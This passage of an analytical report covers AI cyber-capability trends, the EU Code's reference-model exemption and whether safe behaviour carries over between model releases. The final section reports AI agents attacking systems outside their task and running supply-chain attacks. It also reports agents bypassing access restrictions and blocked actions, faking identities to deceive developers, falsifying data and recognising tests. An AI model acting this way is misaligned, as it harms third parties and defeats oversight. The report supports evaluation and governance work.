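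AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date. It calls the curve imperfect and says it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Readers who want to know what next year's models will do are still likely to extend the curve.

### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The table shows how much the horizon would grow at each rate.

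| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |

In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would become about 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second.

Three months of new results seem too few to explain such a large revision. If both estimates covered the period from November 2024, the horizon would have doubled 1.5 times by November 2025 and 3.2 times by February 2026, which means 1.7 doublings in three months. This calculation is rough because a fitted curve need not pass through its last point, but it suggests that the two estimates may have covered different periods. AISI started the February estimate with the first reasoning models. If the earlier estimate went further back, it would have averaged their progress with that of an older kind of model, which may have improved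 more slowly.

The token cap also affects the result. AISI stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models of different dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2. A serious attacker would spend more. AISI says recent models benefit most from larger token budgets, so the horizon would probably have grown faster under a higher cap. But without any cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

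A model that hits the token cap may be unable to do the task, or it may only need more tokens. A successor that used fewer tokens could therefore score a longer time horizon without being able to do anything new.

AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold growth per year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data. These checks support the estimate as a description of past progress, although METR tested many of the same models. They could not show whether the next model would follow the same trend.

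### Two models above the curve

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either doubling time implied. How much better is uncertain, because the suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the cap. Because the models failed so rarely on the longest tasks, AISI could show that their time horizons were long but could set only a very loose upper limit on them.

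AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) finished it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

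The average number of steps completed was a better warning sign than the number of completed runs. Suppose every step is equally hard and one failure ends the run. An average of 16 steps implies a failure rate of about 4.7% per step, and an average of 22 implies about 2.4%. Halving the failure rate would raise the chance of finishing from 22% to 46%. The observed completion rates were lower, probably because some steps are much harder than others. Even so, an evaluator who had seen Opus 4.6 get halfway had some reason to think a moderately better model might finish.

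The improvement from 3 completions to 6 is, by itself, weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had failed to complete it. AISI concluded that its estimate of the best models' abilities can change noticeably when it tests a later version of the same model.

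### An outlier or a faster trend

AISI said in May that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. The earlier results could not have settled this because they fitted "doubles every 4.7 months" and "doubles every 4.7 months until April 2026, then faster" equally well, which is Goodman's riddle again. The April results did not settle it either, because two models released in the same month show how high the frontier was then but give almost no evidence of how fast it was rising.

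In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI made a rough estimate of the size of the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

If a seven-month lead also held on AISI's scale, Mythos Preview's horizon would be about 2.8 times what the 4.7-month trend implied for April. The table sets the trend's April value to 1 and gives three forecasts for a leading model released in October. The three-month doubling time in the last row is invented.

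| What the April jump was | October forecast |
|---|---|
| An outlier, with later models back on the old curve | 2.4 |
| A one-off gain, with growth continuing at the old rate | 6.8 |
| The start of faster growth, doubling every three months | 11 |

All three forecasts are compatible with the results up to April, though the highest is more than four times the lowest. AISI fits the curve to the most capable models, which makes an outlier harder to recognise. In the first row, October's new model would score below Mythos Preview, so the record would stay at 2.8 and the curve might not include the new model.

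Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI thought GPT-5.5's results suggested the recent gains were not limited to one model family. Epoch AI's index supports the same conclusion, but it is not fully independent because it includes AISI's tests. Epoch AI also found that the jump was clear only for exploiting known weaknesses. Companies using Mythos Preview reported finding many more weaknesses than before, but they had also spent much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones.

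Knowing why the models had improved would have helped a forecaster more than another data point. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted a new training method that they could keep extending, the forecaster would have had a reason to expect faster growth. If each had made a one-time gain, the second row would have been the better guess. AISI does not identify a cause in its May post, and it says its evidence cannot show how the pace of progress will change.

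### The December results

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved the range in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

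AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve this range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This was an "at most" claim about models that AISI had not yet tested on the range, and the Astra results count against it. However, Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they solved an easier range than the one it had designed. AISI plans to test models starting both inside and outside the network. Without using the error as an excuse, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that AISI had expected the range to last much longer, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

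The December results make the outlier explanation much less likely, because later models went well beyond what AISI had seen in April. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, Irregular, reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-step attack tasks, also rose, from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. But neither model solved any challenge at the highest level of Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark.

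Distinguishing a one-off gain from faster growth is harder. If one model always fails a range and the next always solves it, the results don't give a doubling time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow. But success rates on Zero Energy could hardly show a slowdown, since both Astra models solved it every time. The two models still differ in time and cost. Constantin gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

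Changes in test conditions may complicate later comparisons. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it tightened controls on internet access after agents in one evaluation acted beyond their task. A model tested under the new controls may do worse than its predecessor only because it had fewer tools.

The results also provide little evidence about attacks on organisations that actively defend themselves. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

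### Open-weight models and the limits of one domain

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. Governments therefore want to know how soon open models will match the best closed ones. In July 2026 AISI paired open models with closed models that had similar scores and counted the months between their releases. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

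AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would reproduce the April jump. It had measured the lag between closed and open models against models released before that jump, and the lag had already changed once. Adding the lag to Mythos Preview's April release date would put a matching open model between August and November 2026, but that estimate assumes the lag has stayed the same. AISI did infer that defenders may have only a short time to prepare.

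A test of the open model Kimi K3 soon afterwards did little to settle the matter. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model performed significantly below the most recent leading models. Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, so a four-month lag would put it level with the best closed models of mid-March, before Mythos Preview. It would therefore be expected to perform worse than newer models whether the lag was four months or much longer.

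AISI also limited its conclusion to cyber capabilities, the only ones it had tested, and said that readers could draw no inferences about others. For example, the finding that open models were four months behind at hacking did not show that they were four months behind at chemistry.

To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones in chemistry, an evaluator would have to give both the same chemistry tasks. Ruan and colleagues found that models' benchmark results mostly reflect one general ability, so a model that is behind on cyber tasks is probably behind on many others. But that inference depends on how abilities vary together, which AISI's tests did not examine, and it doesn't show how many months behind the model is. Even within cyber, the lag depended on the test. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse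 than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when it was new.

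## Rules that let developers rely on an earlier model's tests

AISI gives each new model the same hacking tasks as the last one. A developer with many versions to release may prefer to test a few thoroughly and argue that the others are no more dangerous. The European Union has written conditions for that argument, and some developers have set their own rules for when a new model needs a full round of tests.

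The EU's conditions are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the code's publication date as 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Developers must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

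### Reference models in the EU's Code

Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on hacking risk.

An earlier model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or its developer has fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent a report on it to the EU's AI Office.
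- The developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer does not foresee a materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks, its scores are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
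- There is no known difference between the models that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

The developer also has to leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The Code does not specify how wide this margin must be.

A developer automatically counts as knowing enough about its own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). So a company can't normally use a rival's closed model as its reference.

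The exception for older models is generous because it lets a model that was on sale in June 2025 serve as a reference even if it has not been through the Code's full assessment. Like the developer of chatbot X, a developer that relies on such a model may have little evidence beyond a record of uneventful use.

### Duties the developer can skip

A qualifying model mainly spares its developer scrutiny from outsiders.

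| Duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model before release | Not required |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | Not required |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report, where this helps to assess or reduce risks | Not required |
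| Assess the model's risks and report them to the AI Office | Still required |

The developer can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but it must explain to the AI Office why both models meet the conditions. A serious incident or near miss involving the reference model can also be a reason to update the report on the newer model.

A reference model can also lose its status. Suppose that in March researchers find prompts that make it write working attack code, and its developer can no longer call its risks acceptable. Every model that relied on it for that risk loses its justification too. The developer then has six months to find another reference for each model or complete the work it skipped, including outside evaluation. The models can stay on the market until September only if the developer still judges their own risks acceptable, which may be hard to defend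 if the same prompts work on them.

### Three new models and one reference

In this example, which uses invented scores, a developer assesses the risk of cyber attacks by comparing three new models with a safe reference model. It treats a difference of up to one point as negligible.

| Model | Finding flaws | Writing attack code | Crossing a network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 62 | 48 | 30 | 46.7 |
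| A | 60 | 47 | 30 | 45.7 |
| B | 58 | 44 | 37 | 46.3 |
| C | 61 | 48 | 30 | 46.3 |

Model A qualifies if the developer foresees no new way for it to cause harm and knows of no difference that makes it more dangerous. Model B does not qualify, even though its average is below the reference model's, because it scores seven points higher on crossing a network and the Code requires every relevant score to be no higher than the reference model's. Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 would therefore not meet this condition by itself.

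Model C passes on benchmarks, but suppose the reference model could only write text, while the developer plans to give C a web browser and a terminal for running commands. If the developer ran the benchmarks without these tools, the scores don't measure what the tools add. C could scan a real network and attack it without a person copying out its commands, which is a materially different way to cause harm. Samwald and colleagues list access to tools as a possible source of risk, so the developer can't treat the change as irrelevant. The developer might still make the case for C if the browser opened only a fixed set of harmless pages and the terminal had no connection to other computers.

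The same question arises when a developer lets a model use more computation for each answer. OpenAI did this with GPT-5's "pro" setting and relied on its tests of the ordinary reasoning setting. The Code lists computing power as another possible source of risk, so under Appendix 2 a developer would need evidence that the extra computation does little to improve the model's performance on dangerous tasks.

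Random variation in scores makes the benchmark condition hard to apply even when nothing else has changed. Suppose there are three benchmarks of 200 questions each, the reference model gets about 60% right on each, and errors are independent. A new model of the same ability will score no more than one point above the reference about 60% of the time on any one benchmark, but only about 20% of the time on all three. A model that is truly five points better on each will meet the condition on all three about 1% of the time. The condition would therefore almost always exclude the stronger model, but it would also exclude most models that are no stronger, and a wider safety margin would exclude more of them.

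With 5,000 questions in each benchmark, the equally able model would pass all three about 60% of the time. Developers can practically run thousands of short questions, but not thousands of simulated break-ins that each last several hours. Requiring a precise comparison therefore favours tests that are less like a real attack.

### Developers' own triggers for new tests

Before the EU's Code, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already contained a rule for deciding when a model needed comprehensive testing. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. Either of two conditions was enough:

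- The model's effective compute, measured by automated tests in risky domains, had risen at least fourfold.
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

If neither applied, the policy required no further testing, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that a developer would get from pretraining the baseline model with K times the computation. If a developer uses twice the computation, and better algorithms make it 1.6 times as efficient, effective compute rises 3.2-fold. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question. The measure covered only pretraining, so the company used calendar time for everything that came afterwards.

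AI capabilities can change a lot in six months at the recent pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models can complete more than triples in that period. A particular model may change much less, or much more if its developer finds a better way of using it, but a rule based only on elapsed time doesn't account for these differences.

The interval was originally three months. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and said it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. This is reasonable, since a hurried test can miss what a model can do, but the extension also doubled how long developers could rely on old results.

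The same review reported that Anthropic's tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety buffer of sixfold scaling mentioned in an earlier version of the policy. The company said its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

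Any trigger set as a multiple of compute depends on that smoothness. A developer can safely wait for the next test if a fourfold increase in compute always brings a modest improvement, but not if a dangerous ability can appear within a twofold increase. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment of misalignment.

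Other developers chose different intervals. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for new evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 used a twofold increase. Later versions of both frameworks rely more on judgement. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said it would evaluate its most powerful models regularly. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 covers new or changed deployments that could plausibly reach a risk threshold its existing safeguards don't address.

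Anthropic also dropped its fixed multiple. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. When it releases a model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, a threshold the policy does not define with a number.

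A judgement can account for things that a compute figure misses, such as a new tool or a better fine-tuning method, but it is harder for others to check. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argued that it depends mainly on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

The policy also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. This became more important on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports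 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, because a rule that applied only at public release would not cover a stronger model kept inside the company.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer tests one model comprehensively and then releases three more, each with 3.2 times the effective compute of the one before it. A fourfold increase in effective compute triggers comprehensive testing. Whether any of the three needs comprehensive testing depends on which earlier model the developer compares it with.

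| Release | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the first model | Compared with the last comprehensively tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times, so no new test |
| Third | 3.2 times | 10.2 times | 10.2 times, so a new test |
| Fourth | 3.2 times | 32.8 times | 3.2 times, so no new test |

If the developer always compares a new model with its predecessor, no release reaches the fourfold trigger, even though the fourth model has almost 33 times the effective compute of the only comprehensively tested model. Under the invented scaling law used earlier for GPT-4, with an exponent of about 0.15, each step would lower the reducible part of the loss by 16%, and all three together would lower it by 41%. Anyone who thinks a fourfold increase warrants a new test would also want one after a 33-fold increase.

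Anthropic avoided this in version 2.2 by comparing each model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. The third release would then have needed full testing, and the fourth would have had 3.2 times the effective compute of a model with recent results. Elapsed time also gave some protection, because with releases three months apart, six months of improvements would have accumulated by the third, even if effective compute had barely risen.

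A fourfold increase can still be too large if the tested model was already close to a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's policy therefore let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to a smaller increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

The baseline has changed in the newer versions. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in its most recent Risk Report, so small gains could accumulate only until the next report, at most six months later. In version 3.4, Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. If each release comes with a system card that counts as such an analysis, the baseline rises with each release, and a series of modest improvements might never include a model "significantly more capable" than those before it.

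Each model would still have its own system card, and the regular Risk Reports would cover all models in public use. But if the second system card relied on the first model's tests, and the third relied on the second model's similarity to the first, the company would have published three analyses based on one set of tests.

A fixed baseline prevents this because small steps add up when each new model is compared with the same earlier one. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that model, and it did so for Claude Opus 4.6, as Anthropic explains in its history of the policy. The disadvantage is that once models have passed the baseline, every new frontier model needs a report, even one that barely differs from the last.

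### Whether the Code prevents drift

The Code's benchmark condition is stricter than a fourfold trigger at each step. A model with 3.2 times the effective compute of its reference will usually score higher on at least one relevant benchmark and so fail to qualify. It could still qualify if the benchmarks are so hard that both models score close to zero, or so easy that both get nearly everything right.

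Smaller gains could add up. Suppose a developer treats a one-point gain as negligible and each new model scores one point higher than the last. If each model is compared with the one before it, the tenth new model could score ten points above the original without any outside evaluation. If every model is compared with the original instead, the developer can't rely on the original's tests even for the second new model, because it scores two points higher.

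The answer therefore depends on whether a model that qualified by comparison can itself become a reference. A reference released since July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. Samwald and colleagues also write that if a reference loses its status, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for the models that relied on it. This implies that those models never completed the full assessment, in which case they can't be references and the drift stops.

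A developer could instead argue that it completed everything the full assessment required in this case, because the requirement for outside evaluation contains its own exception for similarly safe models. The Code does not explicitly rule out this reading, but it tells signatories to interpret its terms in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, which favours the stricter one. Adding a sentence to say that a model which qualified by comparison can't be a reference would remove the doubt.

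Even a fixed reference prevents only the drift that the benchmarks can detect. Ten successive models might all match the original on a computer security quiz while each is better than the last at working towards a goal for several hours.

### The case for relying on a reference

Thorough testing takes time, and few people can do it well. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks, but developers sometimes release new models faster than that. If outside evaluators had to spend 20 business days on every minor variant, they would have less time for the models that can do something new.

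The exemption may also help developers that are behind the frontier. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters say they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these obligations. As computation gets cheaper, more companies will pass the threshold with models less capable than others already in use, and outside testing of each of these models would probably reveal little. But such a company still needs a reference model it knows well, and it may not have one if it has no earlier model of its own.

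The rule also creates a good incentive. A developer that assesses one model thoroughly can save effort on later models, but only if it tracks how they differ. Changing one thing at a time makes tracking easier and gives the developer better evidence about what each change does.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that the exemption removes the check most likely to reveal a mistake in the comparison. If a light-weight benchmark misses a dangerous ability, the developer can use that result to exempt the model from tests by outside evaluators, who might have found the ability with longer tasks and better elicitation. The other two conditions for the new model offer some protection, since they cover how it differs from the reference and what it could do with those differences. On Norton's view, these conditions are closer to a warrant than the scores are, because they concern the facts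 that would make the two models alike.

However, the Code covers only *known* differences. A developer that has not studied how a new training method affects hacking ability knows of no relevant difference. Those who know least can most easily satisfy a presumption of similarity, as with extrapolation from animals to humans. The required safety margin should grow when information is missing, but the developer decides by how much.

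The rule also rewards low scores, so a weak prompt or a missing tool could help a new model qualify. Samwald and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation and precautions against models that deliberately underperform. Developers can also underestimate a model by accident. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as having the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. If a developer left out such techniques only when testing the new model, it could score no higher than the reference model even if it were more capable.

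Finally, the developer judges the similarity of its own models and saves money if it finds them similar. The AI Office can review the justification, but it would be relying on evidence that the developer chose and produced. Random checks by outside evaluators would help. If a developer claimed the exemption for ten models, three of them wrongly, and evaluators thoroughly tested two chosen at random, they would have a 53% chance of testing at least one of the three. Testing two would cost a fifth as much as testing all ten, and the developer could not know in advance which models would be tested.

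The AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Developers could prepare for Appendix 2 with METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which has a section on similarly safe or safer models. Outsiders may not learn when a developer uses the exemption, because the developer sends its justification to the AI Office and does not have to publish even a summary of its report on a model that qualifies.

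## Whether safe behaviour carries over to the next release

The benchmark condition in the EU's Code mostly concerns what a new model can do. A developer also needs to know what the model will do when nobody has asked for anything dangerous, and earlier models may be a poor guide to that. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI built in 2026, show the difficulty.

### Three OpenAI models in a row

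On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models would attack targets outside their assigned exercise. It gave them hard hacking problems in simulated settings where internet access seemed to be on by accident. No one asked the models to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried one out from start to finish in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, and the models could not reach any real system.

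By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, based on OpenAI's own tests.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted system outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed an action that a safety monitor had blocked | 5% | 0% |
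| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

For the test in the top row, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system outside the task. OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke out of a hacking evaluation in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Astra never attacked the system holding the hidden copy.

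OpenAI and AISI asked much the same question, which was whether a model stuck on a hard hacking problem will attack something outside its task. Between the same two models, the rate of such attacks fell from 55.4% to zero in OpenAI's test but rose from 6.3% to 29.2% in AISI's.

Part of the explanation may be that AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as willingness:

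P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

If both models had tried in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all, they would have succeeded in about 6% and 29% of runs despite being equally willing to try. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in various unsanctioned activities more often than Sol, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks. Perhaps Astra learned not to tamper with the equipment around a test, but didn't learn the same restraint towards strangers' software on the internet.

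The instructions mattered even more than the model did. The system card includes early results from AISI in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The change of wording cut the rate about thirtyfold, whereas the rates for Sol and Astra differed by less than a factor of five. (Sixty of 499 is 12%, not 29.2%, so AISI may have changed the test or its definition of an attack between the two publications.)

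AISI based the test on real cases, probably including one of its own. In an earlier hacking evaluation, AISI found that agents had acted outside the scope of the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with Sol. The agents had live internet access but no explicit instructions about how they could use it. According to OpenAI, AISI considers this a possible cause.

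Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of the next model in the series because it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. The press accounts draw on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. They give no rates, so it is hard to judge how much worse the model behaved. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

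OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the system card findings quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Anyone who assumed the improvement from Sol to Astra in OpenAI's tests would continue would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be better still. Over the same period, results on AISI's Zero Energy range supported the forecast that later models would be at least as good at hacking as earlier ones.

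### Why tendencies carry over less well than abilities

Developers try to make each model more capable than the last, and customers complain if it loses an ability they use. This pressure gives some support to claims that a later model can do at least as much as an earlier one. Behaviour depends more on balancing conflicting aims. A developer wants a model to keep trying when a task is hard, but also to stop when the next step would need permission. In the formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, success requires a propensity to fall between two limits. For example, a model with too little persistence gives up, and one with too much continues without the permission it needs.

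A small change in later training can move a model past either limit without much effect on its capabilities. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base of GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further with reinforcement learning for future GPT-6 models. If so, OpenAI seems to have thought that it could correct the behaviour without rebuilding the model. Because further training can change behaviour in this way, it is risky to assume that good behaviour will survive the next round.

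Behaviour also depends on the situations a model can get into. Suppose a model that finds a way out of its test environment uses it one time in ten. If it finds a way out in 1% of runs, it will escape in 0.1% of runs, and 300 runs will probably include no escapes. If its successor has the same tendency but finds a way out in half of its runs, it will escape in 5% of runs, or about 15 times in 300. An evaluator who relied on the old model's clean record would underestimate how often the new model escapes, and one who compared only the number of escapes would wrongly conclude that the new model was more inclined to use a way out when it found one.

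In one of its better tests, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra each write a new final turn. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap that large would occur by chance well under once in a thousand tries. Using real work is a considerable advantage over invented scenarios, but other models had produced the earlier turns, so each replay puts Astra in a situation that one of those models had reached. A more capable model working from the start might have reached a different one. Although Astra drew fewer flags overall, it drew more than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

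Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this 9.6% of the time in OpenAI's replayed tasks, and Sol's did 2.8% of the time. In one evaluation by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

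To see why recognition matters for comparing two models, let r be the share of test runs that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The tester observes

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose an old model and a new one both misbehave in 1% of the tests they recognise as tests and 10% of those they don't. If the old model recognises a tenth of its tests and the new one recognises half, measured misbehaviour will fall from 9.1% to 5.5%. That looks like an improvement of about 40%, but the new model would still misbehave 10% of the time when it did not suspect a test, just as the old one did.

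OpenAI checked for this by leaving out every replayed task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of recognition. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the recognition OpenAI could observe does not explain the improvement. This check would miss cases where a model recognised a test without writing that down. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra's system card reports more signs of recognition than GPT-6 Astra showed. He argues that similar scores on such tests therefore mean developers are losing ground.

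Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may see no harm in attacking them, and AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply-chain result. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated, the 29.2% result is weak evidence of what it would do on the open internet. This possibility did little to reassure AISI, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their scope.

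### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose a developer tests a model 300 times and sees no incidents. If the true incident rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, provided the runs are independent and resemble the intended use.

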